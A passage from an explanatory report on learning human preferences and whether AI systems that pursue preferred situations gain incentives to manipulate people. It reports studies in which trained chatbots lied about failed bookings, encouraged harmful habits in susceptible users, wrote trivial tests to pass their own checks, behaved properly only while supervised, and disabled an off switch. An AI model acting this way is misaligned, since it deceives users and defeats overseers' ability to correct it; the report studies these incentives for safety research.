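Developers could also ask people to compare a reply to one prompt with a reply to a different prompt. The two values of f(x) then no longer cancel, and if chains of such comparisons link all the prompts, the comparisons determine every score up to one overall constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the mathematics doesn't require both replies to answer the same prompt. In more than 12,000 experimental runs with six language models, they found that comparisons across prompts trained better reward models, especially when the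 replies to a single prompt were very similar. A reward model learns little from comparing two nearly identical poems, and more from comparing a good poem with bad plumbing advice, because those differ in many ways.

Their analysis assumes that every prompt-reply pair has a definite score on one common scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) supports this by noting that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably doesn't change which replies are helpful. It also accepts that scores might vary so sharply between prompts that a system can learn little about one prompt from another.

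Whether comparisons reveal situation preferences depends largely on how people interpret the question. Someone might compare "call an ambulance", in reply to a person with chest pain, with a mediocre poem about a goldfish. They will choose the first if they ask which reply was better for its prompt, but the second if they ask which conversation they would rather be having. Only answers about the conversation would teach an AI which situations people prefer. As with the choice between the ill person's medicine and the well person's medicine, putting both replies on one scale doesn't settle which question people are answering.

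### Conversations with several turns

In a longer conversation, each reply influences the next prompt, so the free term f(x) can end up rewarding worse replies. Suppose a reward model scores every reply 5 points higher when the user is confused. This has no effect on a system that chooses each reply separately. But a system that maximizes its total score over the conversation gains 5 points for each turn on which the user is confused, which gives it an incentive to write unclear replies. People's comparisons between replies to the same prompt can't reveal the extra 5 points, because both replies receive them.

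Chatbot training usually scores one reply at a time, as if the conversation ended there. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because rewards are supposed to add up over the conversation. Scoring single replies makes sense if people judge them by regret. The scores are then advantages, which already include the effects on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is the right policy.

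Judging a single reply by its outcome requires people to foresee where the conversation is going, which they may not do well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) cites earlier findings that systems trained on next-turn scores improve the immediate turn but make the overall conversation worse. In the paper's own experiment, a system trained on whole conversations with simulated users still exploited flaws in the reward model, for example by stacking several questions in one reply.

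Another approach is to learn a reply's later effects from observed outcomes. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) propose that a company deploy a chatbot, record complete conversations and note how each one ended. From these records, the company estimates Q(s,a), the total reward to expect after giving reply a in conversation state s. It then trains the chatbot one reply at a time, using Q as the score, and repeats the process with the new version. They prove that if the new chatbot's replies have, on average, at least as high a Q as the old one's in every state, the new chatbot does at least as well over whole conversations. In six simulated negotiation tasks, their method did better than the single-turn and multi-turn methods they compared it with.

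Within a conversation, Q ranks the possible replies in the same order as advantage does, because V(s) is the same for all of them. So the chatbot only has to choose between replies in its current conversation, although Q also accounts for the conversations each reply is likely to lead to. There is also no free f(x), because the company fits Q to recorded totals rather than to comparisons. But those totals count whatever the company decided to record. Jiang and colleagues mention purchases as one possibility. A chatbot that learned from purchases would favour replies that lead to a sale, whether or not the customer was glad of it afterwards.

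## Situations people would rather not be in, whatever they choose there

People can stand by a choice and still wish they had never been asked to make it. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave 40 students $10 each and asked how much they wanted to give to an anonymous stranger. About two thirds offered something, and the average offer was $2.40. Then, before the strangers had heard about the money, the researchers let the students leave with $9 instead. The stranger would get nothing and would never learn that there had been money to share. Eleven students took the $9, and nine of them had planned to share.

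Paying a dollar to drop out was a bad deal financially, because a student who stayed in could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given $1 away. In a second study, the strangers never learned where a gift came from, and only one student paid to drop out. This suggests that most of those who dropped out of the first game were probably avoiding the expectations of somebody who knew about the money, which Dana and colleagues compare to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. An assistant that saw only what those nine students planned to give might conclude that they like giving and find them more strangers to give to, even though each of them would have paid a dollar to avoid meeting any.

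### A campus where everyone uses TikTok

Social media may do something similar on a much larger scale. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without an app. The TikTok part of the experiment, in July 2023, had 371 users and 336 non-users. Users priced three changes:

- deactivating their own account while everyone else keeps theirs;
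- deactivating their own account after the researchers have offered all other participating students at their university money to do the same;
- switching off the accounts of all participating students, including their own.

The payment rule gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a student whose answers showed that they would accept less than the offer would deactivate and receive the full amount. Asking for more than they needed therefore couldn't raise their payment, but could make them miss an offer they would have liked. For the third change, the researchers told students that one of them, chosen at random, would decide for everybody, and that the others would receive just enough money to make up for the loss. If the chosen student went back to the app early, the switch-off would end for everyone.

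The researchers later ran the same experiment with Instagram, and with map apps such as Google Maps for comparison. The table gives average prices among users. A minus sign means users would pay for the change instead of asking for money.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Quit after others get the same offer | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Switch off for everyone | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
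| Users who would pay for the switch-off | 60% | 46% | 26% |

Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more to be rid of it, $65 on average. The average across users and non-users was $43.

We can put the TikTok prices in a table like the medical one in the first section. If a campus without TikTok scores 0, the average user scores −24 on the campus as it is. Quitting alone would lower their score by another 55, to −79. If we treat the second price as the value of being the only user left, being that user scores 39.

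| | Uses TikTok | Doesn't use it | Using minus not using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others use it | −24 | −79 | +55 |
| Others have quit | 39 | 0 | +39 |

Using TikTok is the better choice in both rows. But the best score in the top row is below the worst score in the bottom row, so the average user would rather be on the campus in the bottom row, whatever they did there. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. Each student is right to keep the app as long as the others do, so the trap doesn't require anyone to be irrational or weak-willed.

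The right-hand column also shows why within-situation preferences can be a poor guide here. The gain from using TikTok is larger on the campus that students like less. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can therefore increase demand by making life without its product worse. Their example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles that some teenagers dread.

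Users who would prefer a world without their app most often said they stayed for fear of missing out, a reason given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. One student expected to be "completely out of the loop". A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, compared with 11% for Instagram, and others mentioned entertainment. Only 13 map users wanted a world without map apps, and most of them kept using one because it was useful.

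### Choosing between menus

The TikTok users who mentioned addiction would still have that problem if their friends quit. Economists study such cases by asking which *menu* of options a person would like to choose from later. If people cared only about what they ended up with, and knew their own tastes, a menu would be exactly as good as the best option on it.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never mind having more options and sometimes want a larger menu than they seem to need. Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for Friday and doesn't know what they will feel like eating. They are equally likely to want something light, and rate fish 6 and steak 2, or to be very hungry, and rate fish 2 and steak 8.

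- Fish only: ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4
- Steak only: ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5
- Both: ½ × 6 + ½ × 8 = 7

The restaurant that serves both is better than either of the others, although the person will eat only one dish. Kreps proved that people with preferences like these choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. (Some measures of an AI's impact also value situations by the options they leave open.)

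More options can also make things worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning but will crave a hamburger by noon. They give each meal x a score u(x) for how good it is when nothing else is available, and a score v(x) for how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is then

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum runs over the meals on the menu. The person eats whatever has the highest u + v. The difference between the temptation of the most tempting meal and that of the meal they eat is the cost of self-control.

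Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4. If the craving is mild, the hamburger has v = 3. A person offered both meals eats the vegetarian one, since 10 is more than 4 + 3, and the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If the craving is strong, the hamburger has v = 8. The person then eats the hamburger, since 4 + 8 = 12 is more than 10, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4.

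| Menu | Mild craving | Strong craving |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian meal only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |

When the craving is mild, the person eats the same lunch at a vegetarian restaurant as at a diner that also serves meat, but would give up 3 points to avoid the diner. An observer could learn this preference only from where the person chooses to go that morning, not from what they eat.

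Gul and Pesendorfer assume that combining a better menu with a worse one always gives a menu that ranks between them. The undecided diner on Friday breaks this rule by preferring a menu with both dishes to a menu with either alone. Temptations that add up would also break it. Someone might be able to resist crisps or chocolate alone but not both together, which would make a cupboard with both worse than a cupboard with either one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and set them aside to keep the theory simple, while Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the rule excludes plausible kinds of temptation. An assistant that knows only that a person would like a different menu doesn't know whether to add options or remove them.

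### What an assistant would miss

An assistant that learns only from what a student does on campus as it is would correctly conclude that the student wants to keep TikTok. It might help by picking out videos that the student's friends are discussing, and the student could want exactly that help at the time. But the assistant would never find out that the student would pay for TikTok to be gone for everyone, so it would never suggest that a group of friends take a break together.

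Unlike a healthy person deciding whether to get a vaccine, the student can't choose which situation comes next, because everybody else stays on TikTok if the student quits alone. The researchers had to offer a switch for the whole campus before anyone's choices could show whether they preferred a campus with TikTok or one without it.

A tempted diner can choose which situation to face, but only in the morning, when booking a restaurant. An assistant that learned only from lunches would order hamburgers for someone with a strong craving. One that also saw the person book vegetarian restaurants would have evidence that the person wants to avoid hamburgers, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give that wish. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz treated the morning and lunchtime person as two selves with different preferences, so taking the hamburger away helps one and harms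 the other. Gul and Pesendorfer later described one person with one set of preferences, who is better off without the temptation. When the craving always wins, both accounts predict the same behaviour, so the assistant could not tell from behaviour alone which one is right.

### Can we trust the prices?

Students may not have meant what their prices imply. The mass switch-off depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, which never happened, so nobody had to go through with it. Students in the Instagram and Maps groups put the chance of reaching that target at about 45%. The sample was also selective, because only 57% of the TikTok users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed would have preferred a world without the app, compared with 39% of those who refused.

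It is hard to see how one student's map app could harm another student, yet the average price for maps fell from $49 for quitting alone to $17 for a general switch-off. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students may dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. But if the whole $32 drop came from the way the questions worked, and the TikTok figure fell by the same amount for the same reason, the true figure for TikTok users would be about +$8 instead of −$24. That correction is probably too large, since some of the drop for maps may reflect real dislikes. Still, the evidence that the average user wants TikTok gone is weaker than the evidence that $55 greatly overstates what its existence is worth to them. With non-users included, the average is still about −$11 after the correction.

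*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that 60% of TikTok users would pay for the switch-off, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Some users may want a month's break from TikTok on campus without wanting it to disappear. Those who preferred a world with TikTok would still have paid an average of $15 for the four-week switch-off. An assistant that took a high price for the break as a wish for a permanent ban would misread many of them.

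People's attempts to bind themselves can also be hard to interpret. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that committed them to going to the gym more often, and others that committed them to going less. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Making people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, and the researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall. So a request for commitment is weak evidence that somebody wants fewer options, and an assistant should check it against what they say at other times. Such statements were informative in the TikTok experiment, at least, where students who said they would prefer a world without the app also tended to put a higher price on getting rid of it.

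### Whose situation is it?

A wish about everyone's situation isn't one person's to grant. Two in five TikTok users would not have paid for the switch-off, and some would have needed a large payment to accept it. The researchers dealt with this by promising to compensate the others, which an assistant usually can't do. Bursztyn and colleagues themselves doubt that broad bans for adults make sense, because many users benefit from the apps. They suggest voluntary agreements instead, such as a group of students staying off social media at certain hours. (Some of them founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks.)

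Agreements like this may be hard to keep. In the table above, a student gains 39 by staying on TikTok after everybody else has quit, so each member would like to be the one who stays. This is why the experiment ended the switch-off for everyone if the student who chose it went back. An assistant could help friends find out whether enough of them want to quit, and help them hold each other to the agreement, without switching off anything for people who never agreed.

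### Getting used to it

People also adapt to situations they once feared. Someone who dreads going deaf, or moving to a strange town, may mind it much less a year after it happens. An assistant that learns preferences about a situation from people who haven't been in it may learn how much they fear it rather than how much they would mind it.

In the earlier medical scores, a well day is worth 10 points and a treated ill day 4. A healthy person therefore expects a 90-day illness to lose them 6 points a day, or 540 in total. If they get used to the illness after a month and the remaining ill days rise to 8, the actual loss is 30 × 6 + 60 × 2 = 300. They were right to prefer health but overestimated how much better it was. This matters if they have a 10% risk of the illness and can avoid it with a precaution that lowers their score by 40 points. The precaution seems worthwhile beforehand because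 they expect avoiding the risk to be worth 54 points, but it isn't worthwhile if the real figure is 30.

The same could apply to leaving TikTok. Students might find that missing out matters less than they feared, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that misperceptions may explain part of this fear. They asked about only four weeks, so their results can't show how people would feel after a year or whether they would go back.

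However, people can also get used to things they would be better off without. Somebody who has lived for years with a controlling partner may no longer think of leaving. An assistant that always trusted the people already in a situation would count their resignation as approval. It seems better to ask people before, during and after a situation, and to treat a large disagreement between their answers as a reason for caution.

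### Wanting help to leave

A person may want to leave a situation without wanting anyone to change it for them. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, a menu without the hamburger is worth 10 however it came about. But most people would distinguish between choosing a vegetarian restaurant and finding that their assistant had persuaded the diner to stop serving hamburgers. The students in the experiment also kept some control, since anyone who deactivated could return at any time by giving up the money.

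This is a reason to limit what an assistant does with a situation preference, but the assistant still has to learn the preference before it can offer anyone a way out. A student who says "I wish none of us used this" might welcome an offer to ask a few friends about taking a month off, but would be appalled if the assistant got their accounts suspended.

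## Whether preferring some situations motivates an AI to manipulate them

An assistant that got students' TikTok accounts suspended would be acting on a preference that many of them really have. One might worry that this sort of thing is bound to happen when an AI pursues the situations people prefer, instead of just knowing about them. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI ranks situations and acts to bring about the ones it ranks higher.
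2. Its actions affect which situation arises.
3. It counts consequences far enough ahead to include the situations it causes.
4. Nothing in its objective counts against the means it uses.

If all four are true, the AI will manipulate people whenever that works better than the alternatives. But if a cheap vaccine prevented every infection, the health maximiser from the first section would gain nothing by locking the front door. The argument therefore shows that the AI has an incentive to manipulate people, but how often it does so depends on its other options.

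### What an AI could manipulate

The health maximiser changes the outside world when it keeps visitors away and the person's options when it locks the door. It could also change the person's preferences. Suppose it scores each day by how the person rates that day, and the person is ill one day in five. If they rate a well day 10 and a treated ill day 4, the average is 8.8. Halving the number of ill days raises the average to 9.4. Persuading the person that illness is a pleasant rest, so that they rate an ill day 9, raises it from 8.8 to 9.8 without preventing any illness.

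Helping a patient come to terms with an incurable disease is kind, but this AI would also help a patient accept a disease it could have prevented. Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, have a similar incentive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that they can gain by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes two extreme ways that an AI tasked with satisfying human preferences could manipulate people. It could turn a person into a fanatic who wants only what the AI can easily provide, or into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. The post considers detecting this by rescaling the AI's goals in ways that would make no difference if the AI couldn't change people. If people then end up with different values, the AI must be shaping them. This test would catch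 an AI that makes fanatics, because rescaling changes which goal is easiest to reach, but it would miss one that makes yes-men, because a yes-man is convenient whatever the AI's goals are.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

Training a chatbot on users' ratings gives it an incentive to influence users, since the ratings depend on what users believe and how they feel. Data from real conversations show what such training might reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was that of forming false beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

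In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had actually happened. In those transcripts, ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or taken on somebody else's judgement, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. Training on such ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for misleading people, as long as they don't find out.

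Developers often train chatbots on a reward model's scores instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite these problems. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from up to 32 barely changed the share of problematic replies, so the reward model did little to encourage or prevent manipulation. The study doesn't show that ratings caused Claude's behaviour, because the researchers observed conversations and didn't train a chatbot on them.

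The developers of another chatbot in public use decided not to train it directly on predicted thumbs-ups, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). They found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave none after a useful clarifying question.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of training with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, and used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. In one setting, the chatbot's tool for booking travel failed, which users couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. After the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot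 stopped lying about bookings. It learned instead to change what users wanted by talking them out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

In a therapy-like setting, just 2% of the simulated users were designed to respond well to encouragement of harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while it gave everybody else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it.

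Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. But the 2% result means that only a few real users would have to resemble the simulated ones for a model to learn such tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much real people's beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

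### Incentives that nobody meant to give

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that an AI trained to consider only its immediate score can still manipulate situations. The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the learner's score, *revealed* if the learning method can detect this, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. When a designer sees no manipulation, an incentive for it may be present but not revealed, and a change to the training method can then reveal it.

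They tested this with a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting in this game always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a whole point. A learner that considers only the current round should defect every time, so cooperation is a warning sign that the learner is giving up reward now to improve its next situation.

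Simple learners defected. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common when the groups were large. No learner had planned ahead, but those that happened to cooperate got into better situations and scored higher, so the method copied them.

Even a single learner using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs, although it counted only immediate reward. It seldom changed its move, so it mostly received 0 points for cooperating after it had cooperated and −½ for defecting after it had defected. Cooperating looked better because it was evidence of being in a good situation. Evidential decision theorists use the same reasoning to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

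Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and came back more often if they liked it. Population-based training made the service better at predicting clicks, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own investments. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

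### Tracing the paths and cutting them

A *causal influence diagram* can help designers find such incentives before training. It has arrows from an AI's decision to the things the decision affects, and from those things to the AI's score. The AI has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it could get a different expected score by controlling that thing separately. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the score. In the news service, one chain runs from a recommendation through the reader's interests to later clicks.

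Leaving people's opinions out of the AI's objective doesn't remove its incentive to influence them. The original health maximiser earns no points for what people think about going out, but their opinions affect how often they go out, and so how often they catch an infection.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are delicate, and the code that calculates the AI's reward can be too. Farquhar et al. propose scoring each action as if the delicate part had developed in some default way that doesn't depend on that action.

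In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

| | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 |
| Push | 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and then takes the short path for 10 points. An agent with a *path-specific objective* calculates that the short path would earn nothing if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path for 1 point. A penalty for pushing would also work here, but it would be much harder to write a penalty for every bad way of influencing someone's political beliefs.

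If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path and has no incentive to help them out. That indifference seems callous when someone is in a river, but it may be appropriate when a person's beliefs or tastes change. Krueger and colleagues point out that an AI with an incentive to *preserve* people's preferences might prevent them from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

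An AI can still influence a situation after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt ran the simulated news service 100 times and found that path-specific objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy. But the interests still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The researchers consider this hard to prove. Designers also need to estimate how things would have developed by default, which they usually can't do from experiments alone beyond a single step.

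### Getting around a supervisor

Whether an AI exploits a path to a higher score also depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, gave several learning methods the same task and the same rewards. An agent could work in a simulation, where doing the task properly earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1, or in reality, where doing the task properly earned 2 and exploiting the flaw earned 3. If an agent chose reality, a supervisor first tested it in the simulation. If it exploited the flaw there, the supervisor stopped the real task, and the agent scored −3.

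| Learning method | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

Each method was consistent in the behaviour it learned across all 100 runs. Q-learning calculates as if the agent will always be free to take the best next action, so it ignores the supervisor's interventions. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions that occur, including those interventions, and it avoids the supervisor by choosing the other situation. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those that score well. They found one that behaves properly during the test and exploits the flaw afterwards.

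An AI can therefore rank situations and be able to affect them, yet not use that ability, because its learning method ignores the effect. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably the best choice here despite its low score, because it lets the supervisor see that something is wrong with the reward. But ignoring interventions led to worse behavior in another task, where agents could earn a small reward by drinking whisky that made many of their later moves random. Q-learning treated the random moves as somebody else's intervention and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but they learned to disable an off switch when the researchers gave them one.

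### Is it the goal or the planning?

An AI can have a motive to manipulate situations even if it has preferences only within them. The improvement maximiser in the first section had only within-situation preferences, but it still gained by making the person ill, because it added up its daily improvements. Similarly, a chatbot that earns a point for every reply its user approves of could steer conversations towards subjects where approval is easier to get. The motive may therefore come from optimisation across time, whatever the AI's preferences are about, rather than from preferences between situations, as this report has argued so far.

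Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MONA* by changing the planning while keeping the scores the same. A language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It got one score for the correctness of the tests and another for how many of them the program passed. Ordinary training aimed to maximize the total of the two scores. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. When the researchers trained each step only on its own score, the programs scored lower on the model's own tests but did better on a held-back set of good tests. They ran each kind of training ten times. The setting was artificial, because they had told the model to program badly so that training could improve it, but the result shows that planning can cause manipulation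 even when each score rates only the work just done.

Planning is only part of the explanation, because a score that depends on the outcome gives even a one-step learner an incentive to influence that outcome. In a different two-step task, the researchers trained the first step only on its own score, but that score depended on the outcome after a frozen model completed the task. Strategies that exploited both steps reappeared. The health maximiser would have the same incentive if it chose only today's action and earned a point whenever the person was well tomorrow.

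| | Each step counts only its own score | The AI adds up scores over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| The score is someone's judgement of the action in advance | No gain from arranging later situations | Gains from situations where good scores are easy, as with trivial tests |
| The score depends on how things turn out | Gains from arranging how they turn out | The same, over a longer period |

Either a preference about outcomes or optimisation over many steps can therefore give an AI an incentive to arrange later situations. Training that avoids both, as some approval-based methods do, removes that incentive.

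An AI that learns only which actions people prefer still has an incentive to win over whoever is judging the current step. In two of the four settings that Williams and colleagues studied, the chatbot gave only a single reply, yet it still learned to express extreme agreement with users' political opinions and to encourage their harmful habits. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, they didn't find significantly more harm than with one or two. They attribute this result to unstable training, so it is only weak evidence that planning is unimportant.

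Shorter planning can also make things worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives examples where it helps and where it does harm. In one where it helps, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates this at first and scores the first step −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each further step +100. If the AI counts each step by Bob's preferences at the time, influencing him for two steps totals 0, the same as leaving him alone. Over three or more steps, influencing him scores higher. The paper also proves a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change from one to the other. If the change leads to a higher average reward in the long run than any policy that avoids it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

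Their other example is clickbait, which gets more attention today but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system chooses it when looking only one step ahead, but not when looking further. Planning further ahead lets an AI account for the harm it does, if that harm eventually affects its score. It also lets the AI influence people slowly, such as by changing somebody's tastes over several months.

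### Making the means count

The argument assumes that nothing counts against the means, so designers could try to list the methods an AI mustn't use. The forum post *New circumstances, new values?* explains why a list may not be enough. Most people object to brainwashing but not to a pleasant ten-minute conversation, and a capable enough AI might be able to brainwash someone in such a conversation. People's approval probably depends on the assumption that nobody can do this.

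Designers could instead judge every result by the preferences a person had at the start. An AI that did this would leave Bob alone. But if Bob already believed the conspiracy theories, it would keep him believing them even if he began to doubt them. It might also lead people to abandon the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still judges results by his original preferences.

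Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind and find that each either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious. Under the most cautious one, a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, considers it at least as good as having the AI do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this as evidence that caution alone isn't enough, and that designers need some account of which changes in preferences are good.

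An AI that is uncertain about what people want could also ask them. But it may gain by manipulating the process of asking, as Armstrong (2015) shows in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. In his example, taken from an Eddie Izzard sketch, an AI considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

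Suppose the AI judges its future actions by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death, so that each cake or death is worth half a point. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking one, worth 0.5, or hearing "death" and causing three, worth 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the AI doesn't ask. It would do better to judge each action by the answer it has received by the time it acts. Asking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it asks.

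This correction fails if the AI can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that people will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, because its values stay divided until somebody answers. So it avoids asking. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to ask, and might go to some trouble to get the answer. A real assistant could similarly ask people when they are tired, or word the question to get the answer it prefers.

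Armstrong proposes that if an AI can predict what it will learn about right and wrong, it must already have the values that this implies. More exactly, nothing the AI does may change how likely it expects any set of values to be correct, and this must hold given any fact about the world. Without the last condition, the AI might avoid hearing something like "whichever is harder for you is the right one", which doesn't favour cake or death in advance but still makes its job harder. He also outlines an agent that gains nothing by causing or preventing a change in its values.

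### Most help changes situations

An AI can reasonably prefer one situation to another, since most of the help people give each other involves improving somebody's circumstances. A good doctor prefers patients to be healthy, can affect whether they are, and plans years ahead. The doctor doesn't manipulate them because he or she also values honesty and consent. Helping people can also involve changing what they want, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge for teaching and therapy. *Constructive Alignment* argues that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

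One could reply that a doctor's good intentions aren't the only safeguard, since patients can get a second opinion and a doctor can't change most people's minds in ten minutes. With a much more persuasive AI, safety would depend more on its objective including everything important. The health maximiser example shows how easily a designer can overlook something important, in that case the front door.

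Path-specific objectives offer a compromise by rewarding an AI for preventing illness but not for changing what people think about it. But an AI that gains nothing by changing people's minds about vaccines also has no incentive to correct a false rumour about them.

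## Learning only which actions people approve of

An AI can correct a false rumour about vaccines without having a goal that the correction serves. It only needs to know that the person it works for would want to hear the truth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls systems like this *act-based agents*. In an essay on Arbital, he describes three kinds:

- an *approval-directed agent* takes the action its user would rate most highly;
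- an *imitation learner* takes the action the user would take, or would tell it to take;
- a *narrow value learner* takes the action the user would prefer it to take.

Suppose an average chess player wants help with a move. The imitation learner plays like an average player. The approval-directed agent can suggest a move the user would never have thought of, as long as the user can see that it is good. The narrow value learner might work out that the user is trying to save a bishop and choose a move that saves it, even if the user would have rated that move poorly at first sight.

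Ambitious value learning, described in the first section, requires a whole utility function. A narrow value learner needs to know only what people want from their current activity, such as an enjoyable evening or an AI that stays under their control. These wants don't have to form a single ranking of worlds.

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* argues that judging actions is a much more modest task than working out what people ultimately value. People might have to become far wiser and decide what kind of society they want before they could settle what they value. To judge an AI's action, they need to know only what the AI knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in box A. A judge who knows this can approve of opening box A without finding out where the diamond is. Knowing what the AI knows could still be demanding if the AI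 has read every medical journal. But ranking whole futures would be harder, and if we had a process of reflection that we trusted to do it, we could ask that process directly what the AI should do.

### Short-term preferences on reflection

Act-based agents are supposed to follow people's *short-term preferences on reflection*, which the first section illustrated with AlphaZero. These preferences concern only the AI's next action or the near future, but people may think as far ahead as they like when forming them.

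Someone with a dental appointment this afternoon may feel like cancelling it. If they thought about the next ten years, they would want the AI to leave the appointment alone. That is still a preference about what the AI does this afternoon. An AI with the long-term goal of keeping their teeth healthy might also cancel their order of chocolates.

Christiano admits that the line between narrow and broad preferences isn't clear. A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for their research team and live a fulfilling life, with each wish broader than the last.

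### Is a rough model of people enough?

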